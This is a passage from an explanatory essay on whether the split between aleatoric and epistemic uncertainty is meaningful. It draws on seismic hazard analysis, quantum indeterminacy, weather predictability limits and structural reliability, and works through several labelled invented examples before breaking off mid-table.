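This view treats chance variation as real, but it has no place for a probability that expresses ignorance. Marzocchi and Jordan (2017) observe in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Seismic Hazard Analysis* that subjectivists such as de Finetti regard all probabilities as epistemic, while frequentists regard them all as aleatoric. Neither camp alone can therefore draw a line between two kinds of probability. Analysts who want both kinds have to combine the two views, as Kaplan and Garrick did with "probability of frequency". According to Hickey and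 Langley (2022) in *Alternative metrics for design decisions*, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap argued for keeping both descriptions of probability and treating them separately.

Vrouwenvelder, Beck and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation of probability in structural safety*, report that engineers have used failure probabilities for more than 50 years but still debate what they mean. Some engineers read a structure's failure probability as the average number of failures one would observe among similar structures, and others as a degree of belief. Structural reliability analysts often call such figures "nominal" to stress that they hold only for a particular model and set of observations.

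A third view, which Karl Popper proposed in the 1950s, treats probability as a physical tendency, or propensity, of a set-up. A propensity can belong to a single toss rather than only to a long series, so this view suits engineers who think of a valve's chance of failure as a property of the valve. But an analyst must describe the set-up before assigning a propensity. A coin tossed by hand has a propensity of about 0.51 to land on its starting side, whereas the same coin in the Harvard machine has a propensity close to 0 or 1. Which set-up applies is a fact about the toss, but an analyst who says only "a coin toss" hasn't specified it.

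*Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* gives a simpler argument for two kinds of uncertainty. Someone might assign a probability of 0.5 both to a fair coin landing heads and to one of two randomly chosen people winning a game of chess. According to the paper, the coin's 0.5 rests on a well-understood process and should stay the same as information comes in, whereas the chess figure reflects pure ignorance about the players. Learning that one player is a grandmaster would move the chess figure almost to 1, while hardly anything a spectator could find out would change the coin's. But a sufficiently good measurement of the coin's launch would change it, so the two cases differ in how easily someone can get relevant information. De Finetti could accept that difference and still insist that both figures are degrees of belief.

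Uncertainty about an event isn't aleatoric just because the event hasn't happened yet, though textbooks sometimes make this weaker argument. TU Delft's *Uncertainty Classification* states that models and data can't reduce the uncertainty about next year's discharge of the Amazon because the discharge lies in the future. But eclipses also lie in the future, and astronomers can predict them accurately. Rain that has already fallen upstream also carries some information about how much water will pass downstream.

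### A frequency that data can contradict

The most developed defence of the distinction is *Testing for Ontological Errors in Probabilistic Forecasting Models of Natural Systems* (2014), by the seismologists Warner Marzocchi and Thomas Jordan. They admit that the distinction is ambiguous, so they define aleatoric uncertainty by something outside the model, which they call an experimental concept. This is a specified collection of data, including data not yet observed, that analysts judge to be exchangeable after accounting for certain explanatory variables.

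Marzocchi, Selva and Jordan (2021), in *A unified probabilistic framework for volcanic hazard and eruption forecasting*, consider whether the volcanic ash at a site near a volcano exceeds a chosen load each year. A year counts as 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. If analysts judge this sequence exchangeable, it has a well-defined frequency of 1s by de Finetti's theorem. That unknown frequency is the aleatoric part. Uncertainty about its value is epistemic, and analysts express it as a curve built from several models and expert judgement.

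Marzocchi and colleagues use de Finetti's theorem but depart from his own view by treating the frequency as a fact about the volcano, so the curve can be wrong. If the true frequency doesn't look like a draw from the curve, the model contains what they call an ontological error, meaning that something is happening that neither layer accounts for.

An example with invented figures shows how such a test might work. Suppose a model puts the yearly chance of a damaging ashfall at 2%, with an outer curve that has the weight of a 100-year record. It predicts about two such years in the next hundred. If the model is right, the probability is 6% for six or more such years and 1.8% for eight or more. At the common 5% cut-off, analysts would reject the model after eight such years but not after six. An analyst who claimed to know the 2% exactly would give six or more a probability of only 1.5%, so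 six would be enough to reject that claim. A test therefore needs both layers, because the outer curve determines which results count as surprising.

The same approach resolves much of the panel's problem. If the experimental concept is the yearly sequence of damaging earthquakes at the site in the table, the two models give conflicting values for the same frequency. The random-source model puts it at exactly 0.001, and the fault model puts it at either 0 or 0.01. If the fault model is right, it is a mistake to be certain of the random-source model's rate, although that model's forecast for next year was reasonable.

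Marzocchi and colleagues also applied their ideas to Campi Flegrei, a volcano near Naples. They compared five versions of a forecasting model that differed in how they represented the spread of ash, including grain sizes and how the grains clump together. For one site inside the caldera, the five versions gave inconsistent curves for the chance that an eruption would deposit more than 300 kilograms of ash per square metre. Marzocchi and colleagues inferred that each version probably understated its epistemic uncertainty, and they built a single wider curve from the five averages. They had no eruption record to test it against.

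This lack of data is the proposal's main practical weakness. For the site in the table, an analyst would need about 3,000 years without a damaging earthquake to reject the random-source model at the 5% level. Marzocchi and colleagues know of no case that yet meets all their requirements for a test. They suggest pooling volcanoes of the same type, but analysts would then have to judge that the volcanoes are exchangeable. Earthquake analysts made a similar judgement about places when estimating sigma, and it proved badly wrong.

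Marzocchi and colleagues also concede that a person chooses the experimental concept. If the prevailing wind carries ash towards a site in winter and away from it in summer, an analyst can record winters and summers as two sequences, each with its own frequency. This changes the aleatoric part without any change in the volcano. They write that the judgements of exchangeability in the experimental concept are what matter in testing, rather than the variability intrinsic to the model or the "undisciplined randomness of the physical world". *Experimental concepts for testing probabilistic earthquake forecasting and seismic hazard models* (Marzocchi and Jordan, 2018) also explores how to test the concepts themselves. If ashfalls came in clusters, for example, their order would carry information and the judgement of exchangeability would be wrong.

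The two sides are closer than they first appear. People who locate the line in the model accept that it is definite once the model is fixed. Marzocchi and Jordan, who want the aleatoric part to be an observable fact, accept that it is a fact only relative to chosen variables. Similarly, a train's speed depends on whether one measures it from the platform or from another train, but once that is settled, there is a correct figure. The share of explosive valves that fail when fired under stated conditions is likewise a fact about the valves, but the analyst chooses to describe them by those conditions and no others.

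### What "irreducible" still asserts

Under Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition, as with the concrete stockpile, the sentence "aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible" mostly repeats the sorting rule. Its only other content is a prediction about future research, which can be wrong. An analyst in the 1980s who saw no prospect of reducing sigma would have correctly labelled it aleatoric by this definition, but would have been wrong about the prospects.

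The claim that aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible becomes more specific when an experimental concept defines which sequence of outcomes counts as data of the same kind. The claim is then that further outcomes from that sequence will establish the frequency but leave the remaining scatter in place. This follows mathematically if the outcomes are exchangeable, whether one reads the frequency as a fact or as a convenient summary of beliefs.

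To claim that no other measurement would help, an analyst needs evidence about the particular system, such as a record of plausible predictors that researchers tried and found useless. Labeling the uncertainty aleatoric doesn't provide that evidence. *The epistemic and aleatory uncertainties of the ETAS-type models*, a study of earthquakes in central Italy, explains why analysts often lack it. Nobody knows what will be knowable far in the future, so analysts define aleatoric variability by the models they have, and some of that variability is potentially knowable. Quantum physics suggests that some uncertainty would remain even for someone who knew everything about a system, but that is a separate question that no choice of model can answer.

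## Is any uncertainty irreducible in principle?

Uncertainty is irreducible in principle if an outcome would stay uncertain even for someone who knew everything about the present state of the system. Determinists deny that any such uncertainty exists. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every particle. It could calculate the whole future, so nothing would be uncertain to it. Laplace saw no conflict between this idea and probability theory, which he helped found, because he took probability to express human ignorance.

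Writers on internet forums have recently used this argument against the word "aleatoric". They go through the textbook examples (dice, coins, sensor noise, turbulent air) and point out that the classical equations for each contain no randomness. They argue that a modeller who labels scatter aleatoric has only identified variation that the model doesn't explain. Coin-tossing experiments support them, since a machine that repeats the launch exactly also repeats the result. But atoms don't obey the classical equations, and people can't always predict the outcomes of deterministic laws.

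### Radioactive decay and Bell tests

Radioactive decay is the best candidate for true chance. A nucleus of caesium-137 has about a 2.3% chance of decaying in the next year, however long it has already lasted. Physicists know of no property that distinguishes a nucleus about to decay from one that will last a century. In standard quantum theory, the wave function, from which physicists calculate the probability of each outcome, describes the nucleus completely. Two nuclei with the same wave function can still decay at different times.

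Albert Einstein thought quantum mechanics was statistical because its description of physical systems was incomplete. If he was right, each particle might have hidden properties that determine what it will do. In 1964 the physicist John Bell showed how to test a large class of theories of this kind.

Suppose a source sends out pairs of particles, one to each of two distant laboratories. Each laboratory makes one of two possible measurements, and every result is +1 or −1. If the particles carry instructions, each pair comes with four numbers: A and A′ for the first laboratory's two measurements, and B and B′ for the second's. Now take

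A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′)

B and B′ are either equal or opposite, so one bracket is zero and the other is 2 or −2. The expression is therefore 2 or −2 for every pair, so its average can't exceed 2. Nobody can make both measurements on the same particle, but experimenters can estimate the average of each product, such as AB, from different pairs. Quantum theory predicts a total of about 2.83 for certain pairs of particles.

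The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bell's Theorem* (2004) reports that nearly all the tests since the 1970s have agreed with quantum theory and exceeded the limit. Until 2015, each experiment had at least one of two gaps: a signal could have passed between the laboratories, or the detectors could have missed too many particles. Experimenters closed both gaps that year, and the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics went to three pioneers of the tests.

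These experiments rule out any *local* explanation, in which each result depends only on the particle's state when it left the source and on what happens in its own laboratory. They do not prove that nature is random, although they are often taken as proof of it. Bell later derived the same limit for particles that carry only probabilities instead of definite instructions, so the tests count against local random theories as well as local deterministic ones. The encyclopedia calls it a misconception that Bell ruled out hidden variables altogether.

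The derivation also assumes that the choice of measurement is independent of the particles' hidden state. *Bell's Theorem, Quantum Probabilities, and Superdeterminism* (Chen, 2020) discusses theories that drop this assumption, in which the early universe would have had to link the particles to the experimenters' later choices. The many-worlds interpretation is also deterministic, and in it every outcome happens in some branch of the universe.

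### When a fact exists but nobody can find it out

The best-developed deterministic alternative is Bohmian mechanics, which David Bohm published in 1952. Under this theory, every particle has a definite position at all times, and the wave function determines its motion by an exact law. The theory is consistent with the Bell test results because it isn't local, meaning that the setting of one instrument can affect a distant result. If the theory is right, the present positions of the particles determine when a nucleus will decay.

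It doesn't follow that anyone could predict the decay. *Quantum Equilibrium and the Origin of Absolute Uncertainty*, by Dürr, Goldstein and Zanghí, shows that in such a universe, once the wave function is given, the particle's position is statistically independent of everything in its surroundings. An observer's knowledge needs a physical record, in a detector, a notebook or a brain, and that record is part of those surroundings. No record can therefore contain more information about the particle's present position than the wave function does, whatever instruments people invent. An observer can still measure the position, but doing so changes the wave function, and the same limit applies to the new one.

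Dürr and colleagues call this "absolute uncertainty". Their argument covers quantum mechanics without relativity, and it assumes that the universe began in a typical arrangement of particles.

So two physicists can agree on every prediction about caesium but disagree about why its decay is unpredictable. One who accepts the standard theory holds that no present fact determines when the nucleus will decay, while a Bohmian holds that such a fact exists but no one can find it out. Only the first accepts the in-principle reading of "irreducible", but both accept that no data would reduce the uncertainty.

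A risk analyst needs only what the physicists agree on. Someone setting the alarm level on a radiation monitor would calculate the same false-alarm rate from either theory, and would have no reason under either one to buy a better instrument for predicting single decays. In practice, an analyst can treat uncertainty as irreducible if no one can resolve it before the decision has to be made.

Even this irreducible uncertainty often matters little to a risk assessment. In a microgram of caesium-137, about 3.2 million nuclei decay each second, with a standard deviation of about 1,800, or 0.06%. After a leak, an analyst would be far more uncertain about how much caesium escaped and where it went.

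### How far quantum chance spreads

Quantum chance would matter more if it regularly reached everyday objects. *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* (Albrecht and Phillips, 2012) estimates how quickly it does by treating several systems as colliding balls. In quantum theory a ball can't have both an exact position and an exact sideways speed, so the point at which two balls meet is slightly uncertain. For billiard balls the smallest possible uncertainty is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres, much less than the width of a proton. Each collision multiplies it by 1 + 2l/r, where l is the distance between collisions and r is the ball's radius. If l is 1 metre and r is 2.9 centimetres, the factor is about 70. After eight collisions the uncertainty is as large as the ball, and which ball gets hit next depends on quantum chance.

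The same thing happens to air molecules within a single collision. Thermal noise, one of the forum writers' examples, is therefore weak support for determinism, unless one prefers a deterministic interpretation of quantum theory. Even then, nobody could use the hidden facts to predict the noise.

Albrecht and Phillips argue that every successful practical use of probability has a quantum origin, including the coin toss. Molecular jostling makes the timing of human nerve signals vary by about a millisecond, and they calculate that this changes the coin's rotation by about half a turn, enough to make the result completely uncertain. But their coin is a centimetre wide and spins about 640 times a second, whereas an ordinary toss spins a coin about 40 times a second. At that speed, the same timing error would shift the coin by about 3% of a turn and change the result of roughly one toss in twenty.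 They acknowledge that the model is crude and offer it as a plausibility argument.

An event can also have a quantum origin and later become predictable. A chance event among atoms may have started a crack in a valve's explosive charge years ago, but an X-ray today could show the crack.

### What a tenfold better measurement buys

Forecasts can also fail in a system with no quantum chance at all. In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting states lead to very different outcomes. While the difference is small, it typically grows exponentially:

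δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt)

Here δ₀ is the error in the measured starting state, t is time and λ is the growth rate. If the forecast is worthless once the error reaches some size Δ, its lead time is

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Because of the logarithm, measuring the starting state ten times better adds only ln(10)/λ, or 2.3/λ, to the lead time. If λ is 0.3 per day, errors double about every 2.3 days, and a tenfold improvement adds 7.7 days. Each further 7.7 days needs another tenfold improvement. This is demanding, but a forecaster who could keep improving the measurements could extend the lead time without limit.

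The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere is worse than this, because errors in small motions grow fastest and then spread to larger ones. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, describe it with the equation

dε/dt = (aε + b)(1 − ε)

where ε is the variance of the forecast error as a share of its maximum. The rate a governs the growth of existing large-scale errors. The rate b adds error from small-scale processes such as thunderstorms, even when ε is zero. In their *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020), Sun, Zhang and colleagues explain that if b were zero, forecasters could extend their skill without limit by shrinking the initial error.

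The table uses invented rates to show the effect of b. The value of a is 0.6 per day, which matches a λ of 0.3 because variance is the square of error size, so its growth rate is double. Today's error variance starts at 1% of its maximum, and the forecast is treated as worthless when the variance reaches 90%.

| Size of the starting error | Lead time if b = 0 | Lead time if b = 0.0008 per day |
|---|---|---|
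| Today's | 11.3 days | 11.1 days |
| A tenth of today's | 19.0 days | 14.6 days |
| A hundredth | 26.7 days | 14.7 days |
| A thousandth | 34.4 days | 14.7 days |

With b included, the first tenfold improvement adds about three and a half days, the second about three hours and the third about two minutes.

### The two-week limit

Zhang and colleagues estimated the real limit by running the European weather centre's 9-kilometre model in groups of ten forecasts from six starting dates. The forecasts in each group differed only by small errors in the starting state. With errors as large as those in current practice, the forecasts took 10 to 12 days to become as different from one another as randomly chosen weather. With errors a tenth as large, they took 14 to 15 days. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the limit for day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes is about two weeks, and that forecasters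 could still gain three to five days over current practice. For features under 200 kilometres across, the limit is less than three days.

Such an experiment uses a model in place of the atmosphere, so its estimate depends on how accurate the model is. A higher-resolution American model gave similar error growth in a single ten-day comparison, but Zhang and colleagues accept that better models could change the estimate. Others have obtained somewhat longer limits, such as 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. The two-week figure dates from 1966, when Jule Charney and colleagues extrapolated from an early model in which errors doubled every five days.

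Machine-learned models have reopened the question. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used GraphCast, a model trained on decades of past weather. They started each forecast from the best estimate of the atmosphere at a given moment in 2020, compared it with the weather that followed, and repeatedly adjusted the starting state to reduce the error. Over 732 starting times, the adjustments cut the error at ten days by an average of 86%, and by at least 77% every time. For 61 of those times, they used up to 32 days of later weather to make the adjustments, and the forecasts stayed useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days. They inferred that the atmosphere is probably at least this predictable at large scales.

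They found these starting states only by knowing the weather that followed, and they offer no way to find them in advance. Their result therefore bears on whether long forecasts are possible, but it does not help forecasters predict further ahead today. Even the evidence that long forecasts are possible is doubtful, because the adjustments may have corrected GraphCast's mistakes instead of errors in the starting state. When they put the adjusted states into a second learned model, Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather used only part of the adjusted information, which may explain some of the gap.

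In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting state fixed and adjusted the model to fit each ten-day stretch of weather. This cut GraphCast's error by 76%, about as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting state. A good fit in hindsight therefore doesn't show whether the starting state or the model was wrong. Vonich and Hakim now say they are unsure whether the 30-day result is evidence of a longer predictability limit, because they can't separate correction from overfitting.

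Another reason for doubt is that learned models lack the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. A model trained on such data learns the average effect of those motions on larger-scale weather, but not their rapid error growth. In a simplified test system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, errors in a network trained only on the slow variables grew about eight times more slowly than in the true system. Networks trained on complete data reproduced the fast growth, but their forecasts were about seven times worse. The official versions of Pangu-Weather show the same trade-off. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the one-hour version does so for only 2.0 days and has much faster growth of tiny errors.

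If GraphCast lacks the mechanism thought to limit weather forecasts, its success with month-long forecasts can't show that the atmosphere lacks it too. Vonich and Hakim suggested in their first paper that small-scale errors may only weakly affect large-scale weather, and nobody has ruled that out. The best-supported estimate of the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather is still two weeks or a little more, but it comes from models and could change.

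The limit also applies only to the details of the weather. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a model to forecast only the slowly varying parts of the weather between two weeks and two months ahead. It roughly matched the European centre's physics-based forecasts overall and beat them on several measures in weeks five and six. A forecaster may be able to predict that next month will be wetter than usual without being able to predict whether it will rain on a particular day.

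### Wind, floods, strength and component failure

Uncertainty about a quantity is irreducible in the strict sense if present facts don't determine it. No one has shown this for any of these quantities, and doing so would require settling which interpretation of quantum theory is right. In a weaker sense, uncertainty is irreducible if no one can find out the answer in time. This is true of wind and heavy rain when forecast far enough ahead, but not of most uncertainty about material strength and component failure.

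An engineer designing a mast to stand for 50 years can't learn from any measurement today which storm will bring the strongest wind, or how strong it will be. A crane operator planning a lift for tomorrow can remove much of the uncertainty by checking the forecast. The uncertainty about wind is therefore irreducible for the mast but largely reducible for the crane, though the engineer and the operator might both describe it with the same probability distribution. Measuring how exposed the mast's site is may still narrow a forecast based on pooled records, as site studies did for earthquakes.

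Individual gusts may become unpredictable much sooner. In *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (2024), Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues simulated how the random motion of molecules affects turbulent air. In their model the disturbance spreads from small eddies to large ones and randomises an eddy of size ℓ after a time of 3.4ε^(−1/3)ℓ^(2/3), where ε is now the rate at which the turbulence loses energy. Using their figures for air near the ground, this is under four minutes for an eddy 100 metres across and about 17 minutes for one a kilometre across. The time doesn't depend on how weak the initial noise is, so better measurement wouldn't extend it. But their model represents each size of eddy by a single number, and whether real air behaves this way is an open question.

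Limits on rainfall forecasts also limit flood forecasts, but floods depend on snow, soil moisture and reservoir levels too, which hydrologists can measure weeks ahead. These measurements make a spring flood partly predictable in winter, even though the storm that triggers it is not. A flood 30 years from now is about as unpredictable as the wind on the mast.

Material strength is the weakest candidate for irreducible uncertainty, because engineers can drill and test cores from a finished concrete column. The strength also depends on the cement, the water and the curing, which the supplier can measure and control. Some uncertainty may always remain, because measuring a column's exact strength destroys it, but none of the limits on weather forecasting apply.

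Inspection can reduce uncertainty about most component failures, because inspectors can at least partly examine a component's present condition. A pump that wears out over ten years is harder to predict, because its life also depends on future loads and how operators treat it. A few failures come from quantum chance. A radioactive impurity in a memory chip's packaging can emit a particle that flips a stored bit, and no inspection of the chip could reveal when that will happen.

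## Does the label change a safety decision?

The National Research Council panel that reviewed the earthquake guidance uses a bet like the following to show that the aleatoric or epistemic label can be irrelevant to a decision. A gambler can bet a dollar at even odds that a coin will land heads. Once the coin has landed under someone's hand, the uncertainty changes from aleatoric to epistemic, but the probability of heads is still one half, so a rational gambler who would take the bet before the toss should also take it afterwards.

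The covered coin differs because somebody could lift the hand. A gambler who could look and then choose a side would win a dollar for certain, instead of breaking even on average. If the gambler can't look, the two bets are equivalent.

Safety decisions are often more complicated than a single bet on one coin. The label can matter when new information may arrive after an engineer has committed to a design, or when one decision covers many components or years that are all affected by the same unknown fact.

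### Mean and percentile curves

An earthquake hazard study that separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty produces a family of hazard curves, one for each combination of models and parameters that the analysts think possible. The mean curve is their average, weighted by how probable the analysts consider each one. Percentile curves, including the median (the 50th percentile), show how widely the family spreads. The analysts are 95% sure that the true yearly rate of exceeding a given level of shaking is no higher than the 95th percentile curve at that level.

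The panel explains that moving an uncertainty from one category to the other leaves the mean curve unchanged but shifts the percentile curves, including the median. For example, the random-source and fault models compared earlier had the same mean rate of 0.001 damaging earthquakes a year. The random-source model's median and 95th percentile were both 0.001, while the fault model's were 0 and 0.01.

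A regulator who required a median below 0.0005 would therefore reject the site under the random-source model and accept it under the fault model. A regulator who required a 95th percentile below 0.005 would do the opposite. One who used the mean would reach the same decision with either model. The panel concludes that a decision based on percentile curves depends on an "essentially arbitrary" choice of how much uncertainty to call epistemic.

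The SSHAC committee had noted that analysts sometimes prefer the median because it is more stable, but the panel found no clear rationale for the practice. In the fault model, that stability is a drawback. If geologists raised the probability of an active fault from 10% to 20%, the mean rate would double but the median would stay at zero, so a regulator who looked only at the median would be ignoring the fault.

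The panel also points out that analysts who need only the mean don't have to label each uncertainty correctly, as long as they include them all. Der Kiureghian's textbook *Structural and System Reliability* similarly combines both kinds of uncertainty into one "predictive estimate" because the results are meant for decisions.

Others think a designer learns more from keeping aleatory and epistemic uncertainty separate. *A Method for Probabilistic Analysis in Structural Dynamics*, which uses the swaying of a tall building in the wind as its example, proposes reporting the epistemic probability of an aleatory probability. A designer could then say, "I am 90% sure that occupants will feel the building move in fewer than 1% of storms." Because this is a percentile statement, it changes if the uncertainties are labeled differently. It is useful only if the designer has a good reason for assigning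 each uncertainty to the 90% or the 1%.

### When the estimate may change

The panel, citing a 1995 study by Daniele Veneziano, says the mean hazard alone is not always enough for a decision. If the mean will stay the same throughout a project's life, perhaps because little new information is likely to appear, the present mean is all that matters. If it may change, the decision should allow for the possible changes.

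The panel gives the example of retrofitting. If the estimated hazard rises above a regulatory limit after a plant opens, the owner has to strengthen the plant at great expense, but the owner gains little if the estimate falls. The possibility that the estimate will change is therefore a cost to the owner, even though the rises and falls balance out on average.

Suppose a regulator accepts a plant's design if the estimated rate of damaging earthquakes is below 0.002 a year. (The costs in this example are invented.) Under the fault model, the estimate today is 0.001, so the design passes. Geologists plan to dig a trench near the site a few years after the plant opens. There is a 10% chance that they will find an active fault, which would raise the estimate to 0.01 and require the owner to pay $30 million for a retrofit. Otherwise, the estimate will drop to zero. The expected retrofit cost is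 therefore $3 million. If strengthening the plant during construction would cost $2 million, the owner should do it now, although the design already meets the limit.

An owner who relied on the random-source model would expect no change in the estimate and would save the $2 million, with a 10% chance of regretting it. But if nobody will ever dig a trench, the owner has no reason to pay for strengthening under the fault model either. The panel says the decision depends on how much of the uncertainty new knowledge might explain in future, not on how much of it is epistemic today. The label therefore helps only if it indicates what people are likely to learn. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition comes close to doing this because it depends on whether the modeller foresees a reduction in the uncertainty.

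The panel thought that calculating future changes in the mean was too demanding to recommend, even for critical facilities. Instead, it suggested computing a separate mean curve for each expert, so that a decision maker could see how the decision would vary if different experts made it. Each curve is a mean, so it doesn't depend on how that expert labels the uncertainties. The panel admitted that this isn't entirely satisfactory, because it implies that future evidence will prove one of the present experts right.

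### Ten components and a dyke

The mean is enough for a forecast about one component on one occasion, but not when several components can fail for the same reason.

Suppose a system has ten identical components, and each has a probability of 0.01 of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, and the probability that all ten fail is 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰. Suppose instead that the 0.01 is the analyst's probability that the design has a hidden defect that would make every component fail. Then the probability that at least one fails is 1%, and so is the probability that all ten fail.

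In both cases the analyst expects 0.1 failures on average, and the forecast for any one component is the same. The danger of wrongly assuming independence depends on how the system uses the components. If all ten have to work, like the links of a chain, the analyst overstates the risk almost tenfold. If one working component is enough, as with backup pumps, the analyst concludes that failure is practically impossible when its probability is 1%.

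Most cases lie between these two. If the components share a fixed but unknown failure probability p, and their failures are independent once p is known, the probability that two of them both fail is

E[p²] = (E[p])² + Var(p)

The second term, Var(p), is the epistemic term from the valve model. It was only 0.14% of the predictive variance for one explosive valve, so it looked negligible. For two valves, it adds 0.0000078 to an (E[p])² of 0.0000313, so the probability that both fail is 25% higher than an analyst would get by squaring the mean. The discrepancy grows with the number of valves; the probability that ten all fail is still tiny, but it is about 900 times the mean raised to the tenth power.

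The type of uncertainty also affects how risk accumulates over time. Suppose a dyke has a 1% chance of failing in its first year. If the 1% is the chance in any year of a flood high enough to overwhelm the dyke, and floods are independent, the chance of failure within 50 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. If the 1% is the probability that the builders left a weak foundation that will give way at the first ordinary high water, the chance over 50 years is still 1%, because a dyke that survived its first year would be sound.

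A dyke faces new floods every year but keeps the same foundation. The structure in Li and colleagues' example shows how much this matters, if its load figures describe the largest load in each year. Its probability of failure is then 0.27% for one year. Over 50 years, the probability is 12.5% if both strength and load take new values every year, but about 2% if the load changes each year and the strength is fixed but unknown. An engineer who treated the unknown strength as varying randomly from year to year would overstate the 50-year risk by a factor of six.

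Engineers have a standard way to avoid this error. *Reliability based structural design* (Vrouwenvelder, 2014) recommends handling quantities that stay fixed, such as a structure's strength, separately from those that fluctuate. The engineer calculates the lifetime failure probability for each possible strength and averages over the strengths only at the end.

### The earthquake engineering formula

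Armen Der Kiureghian applied this reasoning in 2005 to a widely used formula from the Pacific Earthquake Engineering Research Center (PEER). For each level of shaking, an engineer multiplies the yearly rate by the chance that such shaking would cause a given amount of damage to the building. The sum of these products is λ, the yearly rate of that damage. The engineer then usually calculates the probability of at least one such event in t years as 1 − e^(−λt), which is correct if the events occur independently at a constant rate.

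The outcomes of different earthquakes aren't independent if the engineer is unsure about the building itself. In *The Ergodicity Assumption in Performance-Based Engineering*, Beck, Bose and Rodrigues (2024) call a variable ergodic if its value changes from one load to the next, as the details of the ground motion do, and non-ergodic if it keeps the same value for every load, as the stiffness of the columns does. An engineer who averages over both kinds to get a single λ in effect assumes a new, randomly drawn building for every earthquake.

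The correct order is to calculate 1 − e^(−λt) for each possible building and then take the average. That average can't be larger than the usual result, because 1 − e^(−λt) rises more and more slowly as λ grows. Two examples with invented rates show how much the order matters:

| Type of damage | Possible yearly rates (equally likely) | 50-year probability, rates averaged first | 50-year probability, averaged last |
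|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | 0.0001 or 0.0003 | 0.995% | 0.994% |
| Cracked partition walls | 0.02 or 0.06 | 86% | 79% |

Beck, Bosse and Rodrigues (2022), in *On the ergodicity assumption in Performance-Based engineering*, likewise report that earlier researchers found the error negligible when the yearly collapse rate is small. Beck and colleagues warn that it could be significant for damage that makes a building unserviceable without bringing it down, and for probabilities over a whole lifetime.

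The criticism therefore makes little difference to the collapse forecast for one building. It could matter more to a city or an insurer with hundreds of buildings designed using the same mistaken model. The expected number of collapses would be the same as if the errors were unrelated, but the collapses would be more likely to happen together.

Nardin, Marelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalized Framework for Performance-Based Earthquake Engineering*, read Der Kiureghian as showing that the usual calculation implies immediate repair and a "renewal of uncertainties" after each earthquake. They replace this calculation with a model in which a building moves between states of damage, takes time to recover, and can't recover from collapse. In their case studies of a braced frame and a building on isolating bearings, the speed of repair could be the main influence on how much of its life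 the structure spent in working order, even when the probability of failure hardly changed.

### Relabelling a reactor weld

Engineers sometimes argue that an ambiguous label is harmless if the study leads to the same decision either way. Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson tested this in *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications* (2012), a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory study for a US Department of Energy programme on extending reactor lifetimes.

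They modelled a weld in a pipe that connects to a reactor's pressurizer, the vessel that controls the pressure of the cooling water. Cracks can start in such a weld and grow slowly through the metal. The model calculated when a crack would start, how deep it would be after 60 years, and the pressure at which the weld would then rupture. About a dozen inputs were uncertain, including the stress that welding left in the metal.

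Unwin and colleagues ran the model with eight different sets of labels. In one, all these inputs were aleatoric. In another, all were epistemic, though some things, such as when a crack starts, were still left to chance. The others mixed the two. In seven of the eight cases, each input had the same probability distribution, so only its label changed. For each case, they drew 3,000 sets of epistemic values in an outer loop, and for each set they drew 3,000 sets of aleatoric values in an inner loop. This gave nine million rupture pressures per case.

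When Unwin and colleagues pooled all nine million results, the labels made no visible difference. The share of runs in which a crack started within 60 years varied only from 96.17% to 96.26%, and the rupture pressure curves coincided. They note that this result is in a sense trivial, since pooling discards the labels.

They then averaged the rupture pressure within each outer draw and found the value that 95% of these averages exceed. A cautious decision maker might use that value. It differed by more than 30 megapascals between cases, about twice the weld's normal operating pressure of 15.5 megapascals. The results fell into two groups, depending mainly on whether the stress left by welding was treated as aleatoric. Averaging removed most of that stress's effect when it was in the inner loop, but its whole effect appeared as uncertainty about the average when it was in the outer loop.

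Unwin and colleagues also tried low percentiles within each outer draw. The 5th percentile was hard to compare because in about 17% of the pooled runs a crack had already gone through the wall and the rupture pressure was zero. The 25th percentile varied less between cases, but still too much for them to call it robust. They concluded that analysts who want to keep the distinction in models of this kind need a more defensible basis for assigning the labels.

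This was one simplified model. It shows that relabelling can change a safety figure, but not how often it would change a decision. The pooled figure is right for a single weld at 60 years, but a plant may have several welds that the same contractor made by the same method. The pooled results don't show whether those welds would be weak together, which is the question in the example of the ten components.

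### What a band around a probability means

The weld study's two-loop calculation is a nested simulation, which usually produces a band around the estimated probability of failure. Readers tend to interpret this band as the analyst's confidence in the estimate, but Jyrkama and Pandey (2015) argue in *Quantifying the Contribution of Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainties* that this is often a misreading.

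In Jyrkama and Pandey's example, a pipe leaks when a crack has started and grown through a 40-millimetre wall. The time until the crack starts varies widely but is typically about 40 years. The crack then grows about 5 millimetres a month, so it takes roughly eight months to get through. They assume that the distributions of both quantities are known exactly. The probability of a leak by any given date is then a single number, such as 96% by 60 years.

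An analyst can still run the calculation as a nested simulation by putting one of the two quantities in the outer loop. The first two rows of the table show this calculation for a leak within 400 months. In the third row, the analyst is unsure of the starting-time distribution's "shape" parameter, which controls how spread out the times are, and puts that parameter in the outer loop.

| What is in the outer loop | Average probability of a leak | Band from 5th to 95th percentile |
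|---|---|---|
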